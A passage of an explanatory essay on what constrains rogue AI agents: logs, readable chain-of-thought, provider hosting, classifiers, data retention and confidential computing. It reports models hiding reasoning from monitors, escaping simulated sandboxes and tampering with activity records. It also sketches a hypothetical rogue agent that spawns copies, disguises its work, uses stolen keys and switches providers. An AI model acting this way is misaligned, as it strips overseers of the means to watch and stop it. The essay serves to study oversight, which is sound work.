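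Shared standards make going back even harder. Several logging tools use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for activity data, and both Anthropic and Microsoft let customers send agents' activity to other software in this format. Large companies are also buying the firms that make the tools. Seven of the 13 firms on Agent Security Index's list have been bought or have a buyer, and the buyers include Cisco, Dynatrace and CrowdStrike. These buyers now have products to sell that depend on agents producing records.

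Registration can become a condition for running an agent. In *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365*, Microsoft warned that agents registered only through an older interface would stop working unless their owners registered them again by 15 June 2026. If a company's systems run only registered agents, the company must rebuild those systems to remove the registry.

Staff routines have a similar effect, because security teams write alerts that use the fields in the log and auditors put those fields on their checklists. But if a company kept the log for six months instead of a year, or stopped saving the text of tool calls, the alerts might still work and the log might still pass the audit. Either change would save money immediately, and perhaps nobody would object until an investigator needed the missing records.

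## Reasoning that people can read

A complete log of an agent's actions may not show why the agent took them. METR thought Anthropic's monitors would have caught its researcher if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A model's closest equivalent to those notes is its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to say or do.

Readable reasoning hinders a rogue agent, but this limit began to weaken in 2026, even though few customers seem to care about it. That makes it a good test of the claim that markets leave unnoticed limits alone, since under the simple version of that claim it should last.

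### How the reasoning became a safeguard

Models write out their reasoning because it improves their answers. A language model typically does about the same amount of computation for each token it produces, which limits how much work it can do on a hard problem before it starts answering. Writing intermediate steps gives it more computation and lets it reread its earlier results, much as a person multiplies 347 by 86 more reliably on paper. OpenAI trained models to reason this way at greater length, and its chief scientist writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that much of their capability comes from the written process.

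The same text also proved useful for catching misbehavior. In the earlier example, the overnight agent's log would show forty "test runs", but its reasoning might reveal that it chose that label to stop an engineer from looking closely. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The monitor is often another AI model. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use such monitors.

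Pachocki explains why developers might trust a model's written reasoning. If they reward the model only for its results, training gives it no direct reason to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. Penalizing suspicious reasoning as well might teach the model to write innocent-sounding reasoning while misbehaving as before.

Even so, the text is an incomplete record of what drives a model's decisions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes tests in which models left out things that had influenced their answers, and one in which a monitor did worse when it could read the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as dependent on five conditions that must all hold, so a weak monitor makes it fail even if the agent has written out its whole plan.

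### Why few customers pay for it

Many customers never see the raw reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares suppliers' features, found in May that OpenAI gave customers a summary of the reasoning and a token count, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic could supply the reasoning itself or a summary, but it left both out by default for some of its most capable models.

If many customers insisted on reading the reasoning, suppliers would find it hard to sell models this way. This is only indirect evidence of what customers want, and nobody seems to have asked them what they would pay. Some customers do find the reasoning useful. A comment on the LessWrong post *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* suggests that people may like seeing the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model because it shows when the model has misunderstood them. A summary is often enough to reveal such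 a mistake, for example that an agent booked the wrong flight because it misread the date. But an investigator looking for deception may need a sentence that the summary left out.

Hiding the reasoning from customers may even help preserve it. Pachocki says OpenAI began hiding it with o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it and only secondarily to stop competitors from training on it. A customer who read that an agent thought their business plan was foolish might complain, which would give the developer a commercial reason to train the model to write more politely. The reasoning would then be a worse guide to what the model was doing.

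### What the UK's tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

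One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. The researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need for it. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results: GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about 6. (The times describe the problems. The model itself may have answered in seconds.)

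A competition problem includes everything the solver needs, so the result doesn't mean that an agent could silently plan 40 minutes of work inside a company. The agent would have to look things up, and each search would leave an entry in a log. But some decisions that matter to a rogue agent are much simpler than a competition problem, such as which of three servers people are least likely to check. If an agent no longer has to write such decisions down, a monitor that reads its reasoning will find less evidence of them.

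In another test, the researchers told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still had trouble keeping the content out when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

OpenAI's own tests show that models have quickly gained more control over their reasoning. In March, OpenAI described models' poor control as good news for monitoring. By September, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long. The figure was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These tests measure what models can do when told to, and AISI gives no figures for how often models change their reasoning in ordinary use.

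AISI also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes. When a monitor had access only to the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones had.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning. A month-long rogue project would probably take a lot of reasoning. OpenAI has also caught agents trying to tamper with records of their own activity, and their reasoning was still transparent in those cases. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. OpenAI's safety report on its next major release, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes a further decline in some tests.

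### A side effect of better prediction

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes. It examines two things that developers can measure more easily than monitorability itself: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes.

The first closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Developers measure progress in pretraining by perplexity, usually on a logarithmic scale:

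log-perplexity = −(average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing out their steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles more evidence that this correlation is strong.

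A likely explanation is that human writing often leaves out the steps behind an answer. A textbook may print an answer right after the question, and a chess column may give the winning move without the analysis. To predict such text well, a model has to work through some of the missing steps internally. It can learn to do this without anyone trying to make its reasoning harder to read.

Some changes to a model's architecture (how its computations are arranged) also improve unwritten reasoning. The Information reported that a new technique in GPT-6 Astra improved its performance and may have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes this, according to TVN24's *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować*. The company acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says it did not intend the change.

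The second ability, control over the reasoning, can grow when developers train a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, or on text written by other models. Neither ability perfectly predicts how easily a model can be monitored, since a model that could work without writing out its reasoning may still write it all down. The Russian business site Инк reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI still expects that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

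In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025), who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called reasoning in human language a unique opportunity for safety. They warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

So a limit can disappear even though nobody paid to remove it. Customers wanted a more capable model, and readable reasoning was lost as part of the general improvement. Prompt injection was different because customers wanted that particular weakness fixed, and defenders lost a tool as a result.

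Whether a neglected limit survives therefore depends on what keeps it in place. Better text prediction doesn't change who holds the password to an audit log, though it may make the agent better at stealing that password. But reasoning was readable largely because models couldn't solve hard problems without writing, and almost any improvement in their thinking reduces that need. Better thinking probably also weakens other limits that consist of a missing ability, such as agents' poor strategic judgment or their trouble hiding messages in ordinary text, even if customers don't care about removing those limits.

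### Cost and speed

Some customers may pay for shorter reasoning more directly. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at each of 100 steps, and the customer pays $10 per million tokens. The reasoning costs $2 per task. A model that did equally well with a quarter of the text would save the customer $1.50 per task and probably some time. The customer would like those savings and may not care whether anyone can read the reasoning.

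Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that developers face a similar choice. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that "technical and commercial pressures" could leave people unable to read models' reasoning.

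There is much less evidence that such pressures have caused the recent decline. Инк lists saving on computation as a cause, but the summary of OpenAI's study lists only pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Speed does help to sell models. According to the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model took about 47% less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations of computer use. Shorter reasoning might explain some of that, but so might fewer steps.

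In May, AISI had considered the future of monitoring more broadly in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. The lead author, Jordan Taylor, personally thought that oversight was decent at the time but that people might be "playing on easy-mode". Taylor named models' growing capabilities as the dominant problem. No developer appears to have published figures that separate the effect of those capabilities from that of trying to make models cheaper or faster.

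### Developers' reasons to keep it

Customers may not pay for readable reasoning, but developers find it useful. When a model gets a suspiciously high score in training, its reasoning may reveal that it found a flaw in the grading program, which could save engineers days of searching. Pachocki calls this kind of monitoring extremely important for studying how models behave in situations unlike their training. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it also tracks signs of misbehavior during training to help decide whether to continue.

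OpenAI tries not to grade models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that they don't learn to write what the grader rewards. When it discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, it investigated and found no clear loss of monitorability. It could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the policy.

But the policy is becoming harder to follow. Pachocki explains that agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other agents, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. Customers who pay for teams of agents probably make this harder, because they need the agents to write to each other clearly and safely. A rule against grading the reasoning also doesn't stop better pretraining from making the reasoning less necessary.

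Extra training might restore some of what developers lose. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Suppose an agent is equally likely to recommend either of two suppliers. Its reasoning is informative if a reader can use it to predict the choice, but not if it consists of pleasantries that would fit either one. The method doesn't penalize the model for alarming reasoning, so it avoids teaching the model to please a particular monitor.

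The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Training had compressed one model's reasoning, and another model had learned to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges that no training objective can rule out a model learning to write informative reasoning most of the time while selectively concealing things. Longer and more informative reasoning could also cost more to run.

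Pachocki hopes to combine monitors that read a model's reasoning with monitors that read its internal activity directly. But the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI currently has no promising backup plan.

OpenAI has also proposed slowing the improvement that causes much of the problem. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wants leading developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to reasoning monitors. If only one developer held back its pretraining, it would have a weaker model to sell, and most of its customers would not have asked for the readable reasoning they got in return.

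## Running on the provider's servers

Readable reasoning weakened as a limit on rogue agents because better models have less need to write things down. Better models still need servers, and the strongest commercial ones run on servers that their developers or partner cloud companies control. An agent built on one of these models needs the provider for every step it takes. Developers make money from this arrangement, so they have a reason to defend it that they lack for readable reasoning.

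### What happens to a request

Programs usually reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another over the internet. The customer's program sends text, and the provider runs the model on it and sends back the answer. The model's weights stay on the provider's servers.

Suppose the bank's onboarding agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2 and asks the model what to do next about an application. The request goes through roughly these steps:

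1. The request carries an API key, which the provider uses to identify the bank's account. If the provider has suspended the account, the model never runs.
2. The provider applies rate limits, which cap how many requests and tokens the account can use in a given time. A request over the cap fails, and the agent has to try again later.
3. Classifiers check the request and the answer for signs of misuse. With the original Fable 5, Anthropic could send a flagged question about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.
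4. Anthropic stores the prompt and the answer for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems review them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that it does this for its strongest models because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests.
5. If those systems flag something, a person may look at it. Anthropic says that only a small set of approved reviewers can do this, and that a log they can't alter records each time they do.
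6. If Anthropic concludes that the customer broke its rules, it can warn the customer, suspend the account or close it.

### Why providers keep the weights

A company with its own copy of the weights could run the model without paying the developer and could pass the copy on. Hosting lets the developer sell access to the model without handing over the weights.

Running the model on its own servers also lets the developer charge for each token. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. In the hundred-step job described earlier, the model rereads a growing history, so it would read five million tokens, which would cost about $50 before any discount for repeated text. Writing 50,000 tokens would add $2.50. A developer that shipped the weights to its customers would have to trust their token counts or charge a flat fee.

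Hosting also allows a developer to change or withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted sibling, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the withdrawal the same day. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which the company considered too minor to justify a recall. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that access returned about two weeks later.

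The order was bad for business, but it took effect for everyone at once. If customers had held their own copies of the model, Anthropic could only have asked them to stop using it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when competitors do it covertly, because they get advanced capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

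In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns Anthropic reported in September were much larger.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
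| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which also describes how the campaigns worked. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one exchange per account every 100 seconds. A busy programming agent could easily match that rate, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaign.

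Such campaigns are easier to recognize when the provider looks at many accounts together. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it has built tools to detect this kind of coordination. Although the tools serve to protect its product from competitors, they might also help against a rogue agent that spread its copies over many accounts, since the copies would probably send similar requests at similar times.

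The campaigns also show how hard it is to keep a determined user out. Resellers open new accounts as Anthropic closes old ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Not everyone in the industry shares Anthropic's alarm. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. The passage that Willison quotes calls distillation a widely used technique and asks policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. But two of the signatories also object to rivals using it on their models. OpenAI has complained about covert distillation since early 2025, and Google has published its own account of such attacks.

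### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so the rise could reflect better detection, more customers or more fake accounts. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of those, about one in ten. The error rate may be lower among the bans nobody appealed, since someone with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal.

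Investigators' case reports give a better idea of what monitoring can find. Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents watched for security products that detected the group's malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected. In another, a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. The company had told users that everyone on the apps was human, but over two weeks in April these characters talked to at least 25,000 of them.

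OpenAI publishes similar cases but fewer totals. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts that wrote social media posts for covert campaigns. Their operators had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind a fake Russian think tank and invented journalists traced to Iran. The journalists had placed nearly 100 articles in real media outlets since July 2025, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

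Some cases begin with an outside tip. OpenAI started investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). All these reports describe only the misuse that the companies found, so we can't tell from them what share went unnoticed.

The dating apps show why a provider needs to look beyond single requests. Claude's instructions for them looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the company made money from it. A rogue agent's plan could be just as hard to detect from any single step.

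### The cost of checking every exchange

Checking every exchange for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons has become affordable. Anthropic's classifiers for this used to add 23% to the cost of running a model, and the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they now add about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. For a provider that spends $1 billion a year running models, that would cut the cost of checking from about $230 million to $10 million.

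Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain where the savings came from. With two stages of checking, the cost is:

cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Here *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and *f* is the share of exchanges that the cheap check flags. In an intermediate version, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and flagged about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore about 43% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything, and the cheap classifier accounted for 77% of it.

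Any further saving had to come mostly from the cheap check, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. A probe uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer:

estimated chance of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

The activations are *a*, and training sets the weights *w*, one for each activation, and the constant *b*. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over neighboring tokens so that it would not learn to flag a whole answer because of one odd word.

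The new system also refuses fewer harmless requests, 0.05% compared with 0.38% before. This matters for long tasks. If an agent makes 200 harmless calls, each with the same independent chance of a refusal, the chance of at least one interruption falls from 53% to about 10%.

The 1% figure applies only to classifiers for weapons, and it leaves out the cost of storing text and paying investigators. But it shows that computing costs need not prevent a provider from checking every exchange. A similar probe for deception might need just as little computing, if researchers could find enough reliable examples of deception to train it on.

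### An agent that needs the provider for every step

The forty agents that the overnight agent started can't think without sending text to the provider. The provider has their original reasoning even when customers receive only a summary. It also has their activations, which the agents would find harder to disguise than their words.

The provider can slow the agents down as well. Suppose they share an account limited to two million tokens a minute, and each call carries 100,000 tokens. The account can then make 20 calls a minute, so if 40 agents share it, each gets one call every two minutes. The company's honest agents on the same account would also start to fail, and someone would probably investigate.

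If the provider disables the account's key, all forty agents stop at their next call. Ordinary programs they have already written and started would keep running, and disabling the key wouldn't recover stolen data. But those programs can't replan when something goes wrong, so an engineer could deal with them much more easily than with the agents.

The agents could prepare for this by getting access through another account, though photo identification is one obstacle. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that from July Anthropic could ask users of personal accounts for an identity document and a selfie when it suspected abuse. An agent has neither, although it might steal a document or pay someone to take the selfie. According to the post, the checks do not apply to corporate customers or API users, and most programs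 would connect through the API.

An agent with a stolen API key would not have to open an account. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An agent working five times as fast as a person could finish the 160-hour project considered earlier in 32 hours, well within that time. Its traffic would still pass through the provider's classifiers but would appear to come from a legitimate customer.

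The agents could also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that human attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so each provider sees only part of the operation. Switching is riskier for a rogue agent than for a person, whose goals stay the same whichever model they use. The agent's new model would have to continue the plan from the old model's notes, and it might not share the aims behind them.

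### Monitoring designed for customers

Anthropic's September report groups misuse into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. In all of them, the customer is the suspect. If an agent goes rogue, the model may be at fault even though the customer is honest.

Some of the same tools would still work, because an agent that breaks into another company's network looks much like a criminal doing so, and a classifier for hacking could flag either. Anthropic's investigators already have plenty of experience with criminals. Anthropic has analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and it included only those with enough detail to study.

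But the onboarding agent that approves fake clients does nothing involving weapons or hacking. It works from a bank's account, under proper instructions, and each approval resembles thousands of legitimate ones. To catch it, the provider would have to look for signs that a model was deceiving its user. As of February, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at detecting sabotage in outside customers' use of its models.

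The usual penalties also work poorly here. Closing the bank's account would stop that agent, but the same model would keep serving everyone else. If the model tended to cheat its users, the provider would have to retrain or withdraw it. That would cost far more than losing one customer, so the provider would probably want strong evidence first. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable only because the government ordered it to.

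Agents that work inside an AI company do their work on its servers, and may not face the rate limits and account checks that apply to outside customers. They may also use models that the company hasn't released, and some help build the systems that run and monitor those models. Internal monitoring also has gaps, as METR's researcher found at Anthropic.

Companies have begun to plan for this. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June for monitoring its internal agents, and expects containing them to take increasingly costly measures. In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Two hours is short compared with three weeks, but long enough to copy a great deal of data.

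### How long hosting will last

Hosting is entrenched in an unusual way, because the seller wants to keep it more than the customers do. Most customers don't mind where a model runs, but the developer's prices and protection against competitors depend on keeping the weights to itself.

Developers also give safety reasons for keeping weights private. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July company statement that it is very difficult to monitor the use of open-weight models or apply safeguards to them, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, suspect that scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Amodei denies wanting to protect Anthropic's business, opposes a ban on open-weight models,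 and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He may well be sincere, but as long as safety and profit both favor hosting, we can't tell which a company would choose if they conflicted.

A developer can keep its weights private, bill by the token and catch distillers without looking for rogue agents. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that storing customers' data for 30 days had "real costs for us with customers". By the autumn, after complaints about price, privacy and safeguards, it had given eligible customers a way around the requirement, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Real-time classifiers still apply to these customers' traffic, but an investigator would need the stored text to recognize a plan spread over many requests.

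Developers will keep hosting their models as long as it is profitable. In July, large customers were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models despite a backlash over cost and restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). That same month, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. If customers stopped paying extra for hosted models, a developer might earn more by licensing its weights for use on other companies' machines. It would weigh the license fees against the risk of copying, but would have no commercial reason to consider the protection that outsiders would lose.

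## Customers who move off the provider's servers

Some customers already pay to leave the provider's servers without waiting for developers to license their weights. Others pay to stop the provider from keeping the data that passes through its servers. Both seem to contradict the claim that nobody pays to remove this limit. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will see their documents. A start-up may want cheaper tokens, a factory may need a machine to react faster than a distant server can answer, and a foreign ministry may fear that the US government will cut off its access.

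These customers have five ways out. The table lists them roughly in order of how much of the provider's oversight they remove.

| Way out | Who can read the agent's text | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The customer, and the provider's automated checks | The customer and the provider |
| Access through a cloud company | The customer, and often the cloud company instead of the developer | The customer, the cloud company and the developer |
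| Confidential computing | The customer, and any checks inside the protected machine | The customer and the machine's owner |
| The provider's model on isolated machines | The customer | The customer |
| An open-weight model | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it, or rents out the machine |

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the agent still runs on the provider's servers, but the provider stores neither the prompt nor the answer after processing a request. OpenAI offers this to API customers that it approves. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff can't review these customers' text, and the only content it keeps is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. Customers with ZDR are responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

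The provider can still refuse a request or close an account. Automated checks examine each exchange as it happens, and Anthropic keeps the results of its checks even under ZDR. But it doesn't keep the text it would need to compare one request with another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request. If each variation had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The stored results might reveal that attack, since the checks would flag most of the variations. The results would be much less useful against a rogue agent whose requests each looked harmless.

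Customers cared about this difference, and the providers competed over it. On 19 August, ten weeks after Anthropic's 30-day storage rule took effect, OpenAI said it would keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models. Axios contrasted the two policies in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Two weeks later, CX Today reported, Anthropic gave way. It now gives eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5.2 for a limited time, but only for their own internal applications, and it can withdraw the arrangement.

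Both companies are also building systems that prevent their own employees from accessing the stored text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a free service in which prompts and answers can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software searches this traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning to the customer's staff. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, works similarly, but OpenAI also learns the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic designed its service with help from more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that counts as important to the global financial system.

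Sending the warning to the customer makes sense if an agent has gone rogue, because the customer is then probably honest and may be the victim. It makes little sense if the customer is a criminal. OpenAI mentions an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop as a risk that appears only across several interactions. But each customer sees only its own alerts, so ten banks with the same faulty model might each blame their own setup.

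### Buying through a cloud company

When a company uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor, meaning it handles the customer's data on the customer's behalf, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies to its strongest models by default, but the stored text stays with Amazon. In Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic is the processor. Which company holds a customer's records may therefore depend on the cloud service the customer uses.

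When customers move off the provider's servers, the evidence of misuse is split between companies. Anthropic recognized distillation campaigns partly by comparing many accounts. If a rogue agent spread its copies across Anthropic's own service and two clouds, the companies might have to pool their records to notice that the copies were connected.

Buying from a reseller does not protect a customer from being cut off. GitHub began offering Fable 5 to programmers on 9 June. Three days later, when Anthropic received the US government's order, GitHub suspended the model in all its Copilot products (GitHub, 2026).

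### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on its way between machines. But a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever runs the machine can then read it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent this:

1. The processor encrypts its working memory with keys that never leave the chip.
2. It computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer installed.
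3. The customer's program checks the signature, and checks that the hash matches software the customer trusts.
4. Only then does it send the data, encrypted so that only that machine can read it.

Microsoft rents out virtual machines of this kind, with Nvidia H100 chips, on its Azure cloud. The customer chooses what runs on each machine. Microsoft can't read the machine's memory, but it can shut the machine down and see how much computing and network traffic the customer uses.

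Monitoring is still possible under confidential computing, because the customer and the developer could agree to run a classifier inside the protected machine. OpenAI plans to scan text that only the customer has the keys to, and it would need a place like this to decrypt the text. The customer could then rely on the scan without trusting OpenAI's employees, if the hardware had no flaws.

The same hardware can hide a developer's weights from the customer. This could matter more than the privacy, since fear of copying is one of the main reasons developers host their models. A developer that trusted the hardware could let a model run in a customer's building and still keep the weights secret.

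### The provider's model on isolated machines

Google sells its Gemini models for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud. One version is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or to Google, so Google can't see the prompts or switch the model off within hours, the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. Google could refuse to supply updates or renew the contract, but the installed model would presumably keep working for a while.

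An air gap hinders the agent as well. If the forty agents in the earlier example ran on an isolated machine, they could not email an accomplice, rent a server or copy themselves to another company's computers. So a customer who removes all of the provider's oversight this way may confine a rogue agent better than the provider did. But a company that wants its agent to search the web and answer emails can't use an air gap. If it runs a model on its own machines with an ordinary internet connection, it has neither the provider's checks nor the isolation.

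### What governments want

When armies and intelligence agencies buy models to run on their own servers, they often do so to move oversight away from the supplier. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

Suppliers can have their own reasons to keep monitoring how customers use their models. Anthropic has refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Forrester's *Anthropic Doubles Down On Agentic For The Enterprise*. If an army ran Claude on an isolated network, Anthropic could not directly see whether the army respected those limits. It would have to rely on the contract and on whatever refusals it had trained into the model.

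An army will probably watch its own agents closely, and it has guarded buildings and staff with security clearances. But secrecy keeps out the independent evaluators who found gaps in AI companies' monitoring, so an army might not find out about any similar gaps in its own.

Other governments mainly fear being cut off. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU gets more than four-fifths of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that when the United States relaxed its June order, Mythos 5 returned first, for approved American government bodies and partners in one of Anthropic's security projects, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the order as a significant step toward making such cut-offs normal and proposes ways to make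 Europe more independent.

Researchers quoted by The Decoder disagreed about the remedy. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build models that rival Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted several European providers, because nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models.

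Whichever remedy governments choose, most of their citizens' agents would still run on some provider's servers. If a French hospital moved its agent from an American cloud to a French one, the French provider would take over watching for rogue agents there, and might do it better or worse than the American provider did.

Businesses seem less worried than politicians. In a survey that Fortune (2026) reported after the shutdown, 43% of respondents said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when they decided what to deploy. An expert quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* said most European businesses choose an AI provider mainly on performance and value for money.

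### Open-weight models

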